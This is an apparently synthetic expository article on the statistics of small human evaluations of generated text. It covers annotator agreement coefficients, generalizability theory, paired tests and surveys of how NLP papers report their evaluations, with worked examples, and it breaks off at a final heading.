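# Annotator agreement, repeated annotation and paired tests in small human evaluations of generated text

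## How a small human evaluation works

In research on text generation, human evaluation means asking people to judge texts that computer programs have produced. Most generation tasks have no single right answer. Two good summaries of the same article may share few words, so counting matching words is a poor way to predict which one a reader would prefer. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, call human judgement the gold standard for almost all such tasks. But it is slow and expensive, so researchers often skip it or keep it small, according to *Text Generation* (2024), a later review of the field.

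### One study from start to finish

Suppose a team has built a story-writing system, B, and wants to know whether it writes better stories than an existing system, A. (A system is any model or method whose texts researchers compare with another's.) The team collects 100 prompts, which are inputs that every system receives, such as "a lighthouse keeper finds a letter". Each system writes one story per prompt, for a total of 200 texts. Three annotators, or judges, read each text and rate its quality from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) without knowing which system wrote it. This gives the team 600 ratings.

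The team averages the three ratings of each text, so a story with ratings of 2, 4 and 3 scores 3. For each prompt, it then subtracts A's score from B's. Suppose the 100 differences average 0.2 of a point in B's favour. To judge whether chance alone could easily have produced this average, the team runs a paired test, a significance test on the differences between two systems' scores for the same prompts. The test gives the probability of a mean difference at least this large if the two systems were equally good. By convention, researchers report that B is better when that probability is below 5%.

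These sizes are typical. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) found that papers from 2018 had a median of 100 judged items and that the 5-point scale was the most popular format. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found medians of three annotators and 170 samples in more recent papers.

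### What annotators do with a text

The 5-point scale is one choice among several. With a rating scale, the annotator considers one text at a time, and a 2 means the text is bad whatever the other system wrote. But people use scales differently, and Celikyilmaz and colleagues warn that judgements in this format can be inconsistent.

In a pairwise preference task, the annotator sees both systems' texts for a prompt and picks the better one. Annotators sometimes agree more in this setup. But a preference doesn't measure how good either text is, so the preferred one may still be bad. Comparing every pair also takes more work as systems are added, from one comparison per prompt for two systems to 28 for eight. Teams with many systems can ask annotators to rank a set of texts, or to pick only the best and worst (best-worst scaling). Some also ask how much better the preferred text is, which is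 called magnitude estimation.

In error marking, annotators mark particular faults and name the type of each, rather than giving an opinion of the whole text. Crowd workers can use Scarecrow, a framework that Dou and colleagues published in 2022, to mark several types of error in both machine and human writing. A developer can see from the error counts what to fix, but the counts don't show how much each fault spoils the story for a reader.

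Studies often mix formats. Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*, tested stories that a language model had assembled largely from passages of existing books. Three hired annotators read 30 of these stories one at a time. They judged, yes or no, whether each story was coherent and whether it was relevant to the prompt, guessed whether a human or an AI wrote it, and marked its problems on a list of writing issues. In a separate test, three annotators compared 20 of the stories with ordinary machine-written ones on plot, creativity, development, language use and overall interest.

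### Who judges which texts

A study has *N* prompts, *K* judgements per text and *R* different annotators in total. In the running example *N* is 100 and *K* is 3, but *R* depends on how the team assigns the texts. The team could hire three people who each read all 200 texts, so that *R* is 3. Or it could split the prompts into 20 blocks of five and give each block to a different group of three, so that 60 people read ten texts each. Both designs produce 600 ratings, and a paper might describe both as "100 prompts, three judgements per text". Steen and Markert (2021) make this complaint in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, where they point out that a study of 100 summaries with three judgements each can use three annotators or 300.

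Both versions are crossed designs, meaning that several annotators judge the same texts, though the block version is crossed only within each block. In a nested design, each annotator has their own prompts, and every text receives a single judgement. With the same 600 ratings, the team could then cover a wider range of prompts, 300 in total, with one annotator reading both systems' stories for each. However, the team could not measure inter-annotator agreement (how closely different people's judgements of the same texts match), because no two people would have read the same text.

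### Three questions that "reliable" runs together

Calling the judgements in a study like this "reliable" can mean three different things. It can mean that the three annotators agree, giving the same story similar ratings. It can mean that a story's average score would have been similar if three other people had read it. Or it can mean that B would still beat A by a similar margin with other annotators and other prompts.

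A team that wants to pick out the best individual stories, or to check an automatic scorer text by text, needs dependable scores for each text. If it only wants to know which system to use, it needs a dependable difference between the systems. It can then tolerate a good deal of noise in each text's score, because that noise tends to average out over 100 prompts.

Steen and Markert found poor agreement between annotators but stable system scores. They had 60 crowd workers judge summaries of 100 news articles, using the block layout described above. Each article had four machine summaries and one reference summary. The workers judged coherence in one task and repetitiveness in another, by rating and by ranking. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was between 0.18 and 0.43. Steen and Markert then split the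 judgements into random halves that shared neither annotators nor articles, and scored the five summary sources in each half. Averaged over 1,000 splits, the correlation between the two sets of scores was between 0.91 and 0.98.

That result is encouraging, but the systems' mean coherence ratings were widely spread, from 3.52 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. A high correlation over that range does not guarantee that two close competitors would be ranked in the same order twice. The study could not separate the reference summaries, rated 4.33, from one of the systems, rated 4.17.

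In another study, agreement was low and the differences between systems were unreliable. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, re-examined their own benchmark, in which three Bangla speakers rated how well emojis from eight systems captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Every annotator rated every output, giving 6,960 judgements. Alpha was 0.014. Reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.116 for a single rating and 0.282 for the average of three, which is still poor. In ordinary paired tests on the averaged scores, 19 of the 28 pairwise differences between systems were significant. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the annotators as a sample from a wider population, none was significant.

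A sample of three people can establish very little, so the zero is weak evidence that the systems were equal. More informatively, all three annotators favored the same output in only five of the 28 pairs, while coin flips would give about seven. A low agreement coefficient can therefore occur whether the difference between systems is dependable or worthless, and distinguishing these cases requires a closer look at what a rating contains.

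### What a rating is made of

Statisticians in educational testing have long had to deal with exam scores that depend on the essay question and the examiner as well as on the candidate. Their approach, generalizability theory, treats each score as a sum of separate effects and estimates how much each effect varies. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, introduces it with candidates, essay prompts and raters. For generated text, the rating that annotator *a* gives to system *s*'s text for prompt *p* becomes

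$$Y_{spa} = \mu + S_s + P_p + (SP)_{sp} + A_a + (SA)_{sa} + E_{spa}$$

Here μ is the overall mean, and every other term is a deviation that averages to zero. The double letters are names for interactions, not products. If the effects are independent, their variances add.

The table gives the variances for the running example and one annotator's made-up ratings of the two stories for one prompt. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, shows the typical size of each effect in points on the scale.

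| Effect | Variance | Standard deviation | B's story | A's story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | – | – | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| System | – | – | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Prompt | 0.10 | 0.32 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| System-by-prompt | 0.20 | 0.45 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Annotator | 0.27 | 0.52 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| System-by-annotator | 0.03 | 0.17 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Residual | 0.80 | 0.89 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Total | 1.40 | 1.18 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

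The variances are illustrative and do not come from any particular study. The sum is an approximation because real ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5. It is least accurate when many ratings are at one end of the scale.

The team wants to estimate the system effect, which is how far a system's stories lie above or below the overall mean in the long run. The table lists no variance for it because A and B are the two systems of interest, not a sample from a larger set.

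The prompt effect is the tendency of some prompts to lead to better or worse stories whichever system writes them. The system-by-prompt effect is a system's success or failure on one prompt in particular. For example, B may be good at ghost stories and bad at dialogue. Luck also plays a part in this effect. Verhelst (2004), in *Generalizability Theory*, a guide for language examiners, compares it to a young musician playing a piece once before a whole jury. If the musician happens to play badly, every juror will probably mark the performance down, and no one can tell from the marks alone whether the piece suits the player badly or the player just had a bad evening. Similarly, when each system writes only one story per prompt, the 0.20 mixes lasting strengths with the luck of a single output, and only further outputs for the same prompt would separate them.

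The annotator effect is how leniently each annotator scores. Sadab and Sakhawat's three annotators, rating identical outputs, gave average scores of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Differences of that size severely reduce agreement on individual texts, but they don't distort a comparison in which each annotator reads both systems' texts, because a harsh annotator gives both systems lower scores. Pairwise preference avoids the problem, because an annotator who must choose one of two texts cannot mark both down.

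The system-by-annotator effect is an annotator's preference for a particular system, and it does not cancel out. The emoji study shows how such a preference can arise. One annotator's ratings rose by about a third of a point with each additional emoji, while another's hardly changed. Some systems typically produced nearly five emojis and others fewer than three, so a preference for more emojis became a preference for particular systems. This effect has the smallest variance in the running example, 0.03 out of 1.40, but a small effect can still change the ranking. It accounted for only about 3% of the variance in Sadab and Sakhawat's ratings, based on the mean squares they report, yet it was enough to move one system from first place to last depending on which annotator they left out.

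In the table, B's rating is 2.0 points higher than A's. Pairing removes the prompt and annotator effects from this difference because the two stories share them. Of the 2.0 points, 0.2 come from the systems themselves, 0.9 from how each system did on this prompt, 0.2 from the annotator's preference for B and 0.7 from the residuals. The team needs many prompts because only a tenth of the gap reflects a general difference between the systems.

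### What hides in the residual

The residual accounts for more than half of the variance in the example, 0.80 of 1.40. Some of it comes from lapses of attention, slips of the mouse and toss-ups between 3 and 4. The residual also includes an annotator's taste for one particular text. An annotator who grew up by the sea may rate the lighthouse story a 5 where the others gave it a 3, and would do so again next month. Reactions to the prompt itself, such as a dislike of ghost stories from any system, are also included because the model has no separate term for them. Sadab and Sakhawat did estimate such a term and found that it accounted for 22.9% of the variance, with 32.6% left in the residual. Together these make 55.5%, close to the residual's 57% share in the running example.

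When each annotator rates each text only once, no analysis can separate carelessness from taste, because both affect the same single rating. A second rating by the same person makes the separation possible, because the taste should recur and the slip should not. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows this on simulated data, with language models as raters. Each model scored each response five times under each wording of the instructions. The repeats made it possible to attribute 6.7% of the variance to run-to-run variation and a further 4.5% to stable reactions of one model, under one wording, to one response. With single runs, the two would have been combined into one component of about 11%.

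People don't always give the same item the same label twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) brought 16 crowd workers back after two weeks to relabel the same items, 50 for each of four tasks such as spotting offensive language. Workers repeated their own earlier label 74% of the time, while two different workers agreed 67% of the time. The small gap suggests that much of the disagreement between people comes from each person's own inconsistency, at least on these items, which the researchers had picked because earlier annotators disagreed about them. The result may also not apply to rating stories, because these workers were choosing among only two or three labels.

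Annotators who rate the same text twice may answer from memory if the second rating comes too soon, or may have changed their minds if it comes late. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated with their own earlier ones at only 0.58 and 0.42, but with each other at 0.68. Random errors would not produce this pattern, so both annotators had probably come to read the scale in a new and more similar way. With only one repeat, there is no way to distinguish such a shift from carelessness.

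## What published evaluations do and report

Published papers usually describe their evaluations in much less detail than the running example. Several teams have read large numbers of papers and recorded who judged the texts, how many texts there were, and what each paper reported about agreement and significance.

The most recent of these surveys to concentrate on generated text is by Mei and colleagues. They began with 9,172 papers from the 2023 to 2025 ACL conferences, the main venues for research on language processing. Keyword searches and a majority vote among three language models narrowed these to 1,891 papers in which systems write free-form text, such as summaries, dialogues or stories, and people evaluate it. The team drew 356 of these, all from 2024 and 2025, found that 72 did not belong, and coded the remaining 284 by hand.

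Five people coded the papers, most of which had only one reader. They answered 37 questions about the first human evaluation in each paper, including 20 about details another team would need to repeat the study. They were deliberately lenient, giving credit for any mention of a detail. They checked their reliability on only five papers, and the article gives the agreement on yes/no questions as 81% in one place and 73% in another. Differences of a few percentage points in their results therefore mean little, but most of the differences are far larger.

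### Three annotators, and few statistics

Nearly all the papers (98%) name the qualities that the annotators judged. The number of texts appears in 85% and the number of annotators in 77%. About half include the instructions to annotators, and 28% show the rating interface or its code. The median paper supplies seven of the 20 details.

The median of three annotators refers to *R*, the size of the whole team, not *K*, the number of judgements per text. Among papers that give the team's size, 32% used three people and 20% used two. Sample sizes range from 10 to 23,040, with a median of 170. None of the 284 papers chose its sample size with a power analysis, which calculates before a study starts how many texts and annotators are needed to detect a difference of a given size. Custom and budget seem to explain the use of three annotators and one or two hundred texts.

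Agreement figures appear in 46% of the papers. Some of the others had only one annotator, but even among papers that report more than one, the share is only 51%. Only 17% state how many texts the agreement figure is based on. Mei and colleagues put around 35% at "moderate" agreement or better, but don't make clear what this is a share of. Most published coefficients are at least moderate if it is a share of all the papers, but not if it is a share of only those that report a coefficient.

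Even fewer papers, only 9%, give a standard error, a standard deviation or a confidence interval for the human ratings. Without one, a reader who learns that B leads A by 0.2 of a point cannot judge whether another 100 prompts might reverse the order. The coders checked only for these three measures, so a paper that reported a p-value but none of the three would not be included in the 9%.

About 30% of the papers (82) explain how they handled disagreement between annotators. Of these, 31 took a majority vote, 20 averaged, 14 had the annotators reach a consensus, four picked one annotator's judgement and 13 did something else. If two annotators call a story coherent and one does not, a majority vote records "coherent" and discards the dissent, while an average keeps it as a score of 0.67. Ratings of 2, 4 and 3 have no majority. A consensus discussion produces a single score, which can't be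 treated as three independent judgements.

Only 7% of the papers state that they averaged ratings. The true share must be a good deal higher, since any paper that reports mean ratings has averaged them, even if it doesn't say so, and many authors probably don't think of averaging as a way to resolve disagreement.

### What has changed

Older surveys show how much of this is new. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, covered a decade of specialist conferences on text generation. Van der Lee and colleagues covered only 2018, and later expanded their article for a journal as *Human evaluation of automatically generated text* (2021). Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, surveyed one large conference, EMNLP 2019. Steen and Markert surveyed research on summarization. More recently, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026),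 in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, applied one method to eight years of papers, but they covered all kinds of human annotation, not only judgements of generated text.

| Survey | Sample | Selection and coding |
|---|---|---|
| Amidei and colleagues | 135 papers, 2008–2018 | Only evaluations in which agreement could be measured |
| Van der Lee and colleagues | 89 papers, 2018 | One generation conference and four tracks of ACL; some had no human evaluation |
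| Card and colleagues | 86 papers with 97 experiments, 2019 | Search for "human eval"; full details only for the 51 experiments with rating scales |
| Steen and Markert | 58 papers with 95 studies, 2017–2019 | New summarization systems; one author coded, and both discussed hard cases |
| Kunilovskaya and colleagues | 1,603 papers with 2,667 annotation tasks, 2018–2025 | Keyword search; a language model extracted the details |

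Small designs were already common in the rating experiments that Card and colleagues examined, where 57% collected three ratings per item, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and only 18% used more than 200. Summarization studies were smaller, perhaps because the texts take longer to read. Of the 95 in Steen and Markert's survey, 76 used fewer than 100 documents, most often between 20 and 34.

The medians of 100 items in 2018 and 170 in 2024–2025 don't establish that evaluations grew, because the surveys cover different kinds of paper and don't count the same thing. An "item" may be a prompt, a text or a set of texts that the annotator compares, so the running example could count as either 100 or 200 items.

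Reports of agreement have almost certainly become more common. Van der Lee and colleagues found them in 12.5% of the 2018 papers that had a human evaluation, or about six papers. Amidei and colleagues found them in 24 of their 135 papers (18%), and 16 of the 24 dated from the last three years of the decade. Even allowing for differences between the samples, the rise to 46% is large.

The older figures were also low. Amidei, Piwek and Willis found an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62 in the five papers that used it. Two other chance-corrected coefficients, Fleiss' kappa and Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.53 and 0.40. By a common rule of Krippendorff's, researchers should discard data below 0.67 and treat anything up to 0.8 as tentative, so most of these evaluations would fail. This is the basis for the often-repeated finding that most evaluation data for generated text is unreliable, and it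 comes from 24 papers, not 135. The finding also depends on the rule used, since an alpha of 0.62 counts as "substantial" agreement on another popular scale, by Landis and Koch. Amidei and colleagues did not conclude that researchers should discard the data, and argued for reporting correlations alongside agreement.

There is no comparable trend for statistical testing. A third of the 2018 papers in van der Lee and colleagues' survey had some statistical analysis of the human ratings, and 24% of the EMNLP 2019 experiments had a significance test. Authors at EMNLP more often bolded or starred the best score (63%), which doesn't tell readers whether they are claiming a real difference. In the summarization survey, 47 of the 95 studies had no statistical analysis. Among the rest, the most common choices were analysis of variance (18 studies) and the t-test (16), usually as a series of paired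 tests. These figures can't be compared with the 9% for 2024–2025, which counts something else. Power analysis was almost absent then too. Card and colleagues found only one, in a paper that did not compare a new system with a baseline.

The long survey by Kunilovskaya and colleagues is better suited to measuring change, because the same language model coded the early and the late papers. On a test set of 41 papers, the model matched the final human coding about as well as two human coders matched each other. Between 2018–2021 and 2022–2025, the share of annotation tasks with a stated total number of annotators rose from 49% to 68%. By their counts, the share with an agreement measure rose from 34% to 42%. The share with a stated number of annotators per item fell from 69% to 63%, which gives no sign of progress, though the change is small for a detail on which the model and the human coding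 matched only 69% of the time.

In 2022 the ACL conferences introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and annotation. Reporting had been improving steadily until then, and it improved more slowly afterwards. The checklist may have formalized habits that were already spreading, so the slowdown doesn't mean that it failed. Throughout the eight years, authors documented their evaluations of system output less fully than their work on building datasets, even though a paper's main claim often depends on the evaluation.

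The purpose of human ratings is also changing. Using an automatic filter, Mei and colleagues found human evaluations in 61% of papers on longer generated texts in 2023 and 43% in 2025. Half of the papers they coded by hand also used language models as judges, and some teams now collect human ratings largely to check those judges. Low agreement matters more when ratings are used to check judges than when they are used to compare systems.

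### One description, many designs

Even a paper that gives both the sample size and the judgements per text can leave out the most important part of the design, which is how many annotators there were and how the texts were divided among them. "100 texts, 3 judgements each" fits three annotators, 300, or any number in between. If crowdworkers can take as many texts as they like, one may judge 90 and another only two.

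The number of annotators matters because of their preferences for particular systems. Suppose that in the running example each annotator reads both systems' stories for a prompt, and use the illustrative variance of 0.03 for the system-by-annotator effect. The error that these preferences add to B's average lead has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.03}{R}}$$

provided that every annotator does the same amount of work. With three annotators this is 0.14 of a point, not far short of the 0.2 by which B leads. With 300 it is 0.014, which is negligible. Adding prompts does nothing to reduce it if the same three people read them all.

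Steen and Markert found that a reader could reconstruct the whole design in 26 of 95 studies. Fifty-eight studies did not report the total number of annotators, and 28 did not report the number of judgements per summary. Reporting was worst in crowdsourced studies, with a full design in only six of 49.

A small team that reads everything is probably the more common arrangement. Almost all of the 26 fully described studies worked this way, as did 83% of the papers from 2018 for which van der Lee and colleagues could find the relevant figures. In the EMNLP 2019 experiments, the most common total number of annotators was three. This evidence is slightly biased towards small teams, because "three annotators rated every text" is the easiest design to describe, and papers that don't explain their design may be more likely to have used a complicated one. Recruitment has also shifted from crowds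 to groups that are usually smaller. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that crowdsourcing fell from 47% of annotation tasks in 2018–2021 to 25% in 2022–2025, while the use of students, experts, colleagues and other specified groups rose from 32% to 53%.

A paper can state in one sentence which annotators rated which stories, for example "The same three annotators rated both stories for all 100 prompts" or "60 annotators worked in 20 groups of three, and each group rated both stories for five prompts".

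### Unreported steps and wrong conclusions

A team may have trained its annotators, calculated alpha and run a paired test, but left all three out of the paper to save space. Kunilovskaya and colleagues explicitly warn against treating an omission as evidence that a step did not happen. They also suspect that their own percentages are too favourable, because a keyword search tends to find papers that emphasise their human annotation. It would be more worrying if researchers left out agreement figures because they were low. Published coefficients would then overstate how well annotators agree, and no survey of published papers could detect it.

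Authors who mention a step may not have carried it out properly. Of the 24 papers with agreement figures in Amidei and colleagues' survey, nine used a coefficient that did not suit the data, such as one for unordered categories on ratings with equal steps. Only five referred to any scale for interpreting the result. A survey that records only whether papers report agreement would count all 24 equally.

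It is even harder to tell this way whether the papers' conclusions are wrong, because a system can be better even though nobody tested the difference, and a study with low agreement can still rank systems correctly. Card and colleagues looked for one indirect sign of a bias towards publishing favourable results. Small studies have noisier results, so if teams tend to publish only when their new system wins, small published studies should show larger leads than big ones. In 117 comparisons between a new system and its best competitor, larger samples went with slightly smaller leads, but the correlation was only −0.07, well within what chance would produce, so the result doesn't settle whether such a bias exists.

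Papers rarely report how much annotators differ in leniency or in their preferences between systems, though researchers need to know both to learn how often such studies go wrong. Card and colleagues therefore had to estimate these quantities for their simulations from a few large datasets with public or privately shared ratings, while Steen and Markert collected their own ratings.

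## What agreement coefficients measure and why they come out low

Most published agreement figures are chance-corrected coefficients such as Krippendorff's alpha. A coefficient can be low because annotators rate the same text very differently, or because the texts are so similar that even small disagreements are as large as the differences between texts. Readers can't tell which from the coefficient alone.

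### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of texts to which two annotators give the same label. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1. They match on six, so raw agreement is 60%. But Meg uses 1 for two items and Owen uses it for four. If each had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen 1 for 8% of items (0.2 × 0.4) and 0 for 48% (0.8 × 0.6). Chance alone would therefore produce 56% agreement, and Meg and Owen exceed that by only four of a possible 44 percentage points.

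Cohen's kappa expresses that gain as a share of the possible gain:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here *A*ₒ is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. For Meg and Owen, kappa is 0.04/0.44, or 0.09.

Cohen's kappa is for two annotators who both label every text. Fleiss' kappa has the same form but allows more annotators. Observed agreement on a text is then the share of matching pairs, so the labels "good", "good" and "bad" score one third. For *n* texts with *K* judgements each,

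$$A_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{K(K-1)}, \qquad A_e = \sum_j p_j^2$$

where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of annotators who gave text *i* the label *j*, and *p*ⱼ is that label's share of all the labels in the study.

Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa estimate chance agreement differently. Cohen's uses each annotator's own label frequencies, so if one annotator says "good" far more often than the other, part of the resulting disagreement counts as expected. Fleiss' pools everyone's labels and does not discount that disagreement. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, recommend the pooled version for judging whether other annotators would produce the same labels. They add that the choice seldom changes the value much and matters less as the number of annotators grows.

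Neither kappa suits a 5-point scale very well, because both treat a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Weighted Cohen's kappa counts close ratings as partial agreement, but it only works for two annotators.

### Krippendorff's alpha by hand

Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of each disagreement into account for any number of annotators. It compares disagreements rather than agreements:

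$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*ₒ is the average distance between two ratings of the same text, and *D*ₑ is the average distance between any two ratings in the study, whichever texts they belong to. The researcher chooses the distance. For unordered (nominal) labels, it is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. For ratings with equal steps (interval data), it is the squared difference, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. For ranks (ordinal data), it depends on how many of the study's ratings lie between the two values.

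Suppose three annotators give four stories the ratings (4, 5, 4), (4, 4, 5), (5, 4, 5) and (3, 4, 4). No two ratings of a story differ by more than a point, and most people would say the annotators largely agree.

Each story has three pairs of ratings, one that matches and two that are a point apart. The average squared difference is therefore 2/3 for every story, and *D*ₒ is 0.67. The 12 ratings together consist of one 3, seven 4s and four 5s, which form 66 pairs. Seven of these pairs are a 3 and a 4, and 28 are a 4 and a 5, each with a squared difference of 1. Another four are a 3 and a 5, with a squared difference of 4. The rest match. *D*ₑ is therefore (7 + 28 + 16)/66, or 0.77, and

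$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{0.67}{0.77} \approx 0.14$$

If a poor story that the annotators rate (1, 2, 2) replaces the last one, *D*ₒ is still 0.67, because they disagree about it exactly as much as they did about the old story. But the 12 ratings now run from 1 to 5, and the squared differences over the 66 pairs add up to 243 instead of 51. This raises *D*ₑ to 3.68 and alpha from 0.14 to 0.82, although the annotators are no more consistent than before.

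Alpha also depends on the choice of distance. On the same two sets of ratings, nominal alpha is −0.13 for one set and 0.10 for the other, while ordinal alpha is 0.11 and 0.55. To interpret a reported alpha of 0.55, a reader needs to know which distance the paper used.

Alpha doesn't require every annotator to rate every text, so a team can use it in the block design, where 60 people read ten stories each. With nominal labels, it is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. Even when two annotators rate every text, alpha can differ slightly from Cohen's kappa. For Meg and Owen, alpha is 0.095 and Cohen's kappa is 0.091. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, equates the two in this case, which is not quite right.

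### The same lesson in variances

Artstein and Poesio show that interval alpha is a comparison of two variances:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{s^2_{\text{within}}}{s^2_{\text{total}}}$$

The numerator is the variance of the ratings around each text's mean, and the denominator is the variance of all the ratings. In the four-story example, the numerator is 0.33 in both versions, while the denominator grows from 0.39 to 1.84.

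This makes alpha a close relative of the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between texts:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{text}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{text}} + \sigma^2_{\text{other}}}$$

In the running example, the prompt and system-by-prompt effects together give the stories a variance of 0.30, if we ignore the small difference between the systems' averages. The reliability of a single judgement is therefore 0.30/1.40, or 0.21.

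Suppose that both systems improve until they write a decent story for nearly every prompt, and the variance between stories falls from 0.30 to 0.10. The annotators are as careful, lenient and opinionated as before, so the other 1.10 of the variance does not change. Reliability drops to 0.10/1.20, or 0.08. This drop matters to a team that wants to pick out the best individual stories, because the ratings now distinguish between stories less reliably. The change may even help a team compare A with B, because a lead that varies less from prompt to prompt depends less on which prompts the team chose.

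James lists six common versions of the ICC, which can give quite different values for the same ratings. Only some count differences in annotators' leniency as error. In the running example, leaving the annotator effect of 0.27 out of the error raises the single-judgement value from 0.21 to 0.27 (0.30/1.13). Three of the six versions measure the reliability of a single rating, and the other three measure the reliability of an average of several ratings, which is higher. If a paper reports only an "ICC", readers can't tell which version it used.

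| Measure | Data | Annotators | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Unordered labels | Pairs | High by chance when there are few labels or one label dominates |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered labels | Two, both labelling every text | Near misses count as full disagreements |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered labels | Two, both labelling every text | The value depends on the weights |
| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered labels | Three or more, with equal numbers per text | Near misses count as full disagreements |
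| Krippendorff's alpha | Any, with a suitable distance | Two or more, with gaps allowed | The value depends on the distance |
| ICC | Numerical ratings | Two or more | Several versions share one name |

### How often texts are this similar

Ratings of generated text tend to cluster near the top of the scale, and did so even when systems were much weaker than today's. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) had three crowd workers rate each of 2,460 short outputs, such as descriptions of restaurants, on a 6-point scale. The top two points accounted for 79% of outputs on informativeness, 64% on naturalness and 58% on overall quality, while the bottom two never accounted for more than 7%. The ICC was 0.45. The annotators had little chance to show that they could tell good outputs from bad, though we can't tell from these figures what the ICC would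 have been with a wider spread of outputs.

The pattern in the four-story example also appears in a small psychiatric study, *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025), in which experts scored analyses by human researchers and by three language models from 1 to 5. The human analysis had the highest mean, 4.56, and the lowest alpha, 0.55. About 86% of its scores were within a point of each other, and the disagreement was mostly between 4s and 5s. The analysis by Gemini, one of the models, had a mean of 4.21 and an alpha of 0.84, so a high mean doesn't guarantee a low alpha.

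Two studies' coefficients are therefore comparable only if their texts vary in quality to a similar degree. A team could also raise its alpha by adding a few very bad texts to the set, without improving the annotation.

### When one label is rare

Yes/no judgements have a similar problem. Suppose two annotators check 100 stories for incoherence. Both pass 91 stories, both flag the same three, and each flags another three that the other passes. They agree on 94% of the stories. But each flags only 6%, and two people flagging stories at random at that rate would agree on 89%, so kappa is 0.47.

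Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare, kappa is roughly the probability that a story flagged by one annotator is also flagged by the other. Here that is three out of six, or 0.5. They consider the low value justified because someone who passed every story without reading it would also reach high raw agreement, and only the rare label shows whether annotators can tell the difference. This seems right for comparing systems. If A and B differ in how often they lose the plot, the evidence is in the flagged stories, and the 91 that both annotators passed are little help in deciding which system is better.

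Kappa then depends on very few stories. If one of the annotators had flagged one more of the disputed stories, it would have been 0.59. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers four real studies in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive and alpha was below 0.45, although raw agreement was above 85%. With 100 texts per study, a single changed label could move alpha considerably.

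Raw agreement can also make annotators look more consistent than they are in less lopsided data. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports raw agreement of 0.83 between human judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, but an alpha of only 0.48. A reader given just one of these numbers would get quite a different impression depending on which it was.

### Indices that stay high

Some researchers respond to low coefficients by choosing an index that is less sensitive to similar texts or rare labels, such as Gwet's AC1, which James describes as more stable when labels are unevenly distributed. In the incoherence example, chance agreement is 11% under AC1's formula and 89% under kappa's, and AC1 comes to 0.93. But two people who each flagged 6% of stories at random would be expected to get an AC1 of about 0.87, so a high AC1 doesn't prove that the annotators read the stories.

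For rating scales there is a family of indices called *r*wg, from research on organisations. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, gives the basic formula for a scale with *c* points:

$$r_{wg} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{(c^2-1)/12}$$

Here *s*² is the variance of the ratings of one text, and the denominator is the variance that would result if annotators used every point on the scale equally often, which is 2 on a 5-point scale. Ratings of 4, 5 and 4 have a variance of 0.33, so *r*wg is 0.83. A variant, *r*\*wg, replaces the denominator with the largest possible variance, which occurs when half the annotators choose 1 and half choose 5. That variance is 4, so the index rises to 0.92.

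Neither formula accounts for differences between texts. In the four-story example, *r*wg is 0.83 for every story, including the bad one, while interval alpha rises from 0.14 to 0.82. The index is therefore useful for finding texts that divide the annotators, which a single coefficient for the whole study can't do, but it doesn't show that the annotators can tell one text from another.

Unused scale points inflate *r*wg but not alpha. If the same annotators had a 7-point scale and still gave only 3s, 4s and 5s, the denominator would be 4 instead of 2, and *r*wg would rise from 0.83 to 0.92. Alpha would not change, because it is calculated only from the values that annotators use. *Managers' Micro-Communities Matter*, a study of therapists' views of their workplaces, criticises the assumption in *r*wg that every point is equally likely, since people often favour the upper end. Yet *Turkish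 Validation of the User Version of the Mobile Application Rating Scale* prefers *r*wg to the ICC because most answers were 3, 4 or 5.

*Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (Alam, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall *r*\*wg of 0.84 for 8,617 generated texts in six languages, each rated by two annotators on four qualities, and concludes that the annotations were reliable. But the mean rating was 4.33 out of 5. Two annotators who never read the texts and rated at random, giving a 5 half the time, a 4 in 35% of cases, a 3 in 13% and a 2 in 2%, would have the same mean and an expected *r*\*wg of about 0.85. The real annotators may well have been careful, but this index can't show it. Alpha or an ICC on the same ratings would be more informative.

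### Where the thresholds come from

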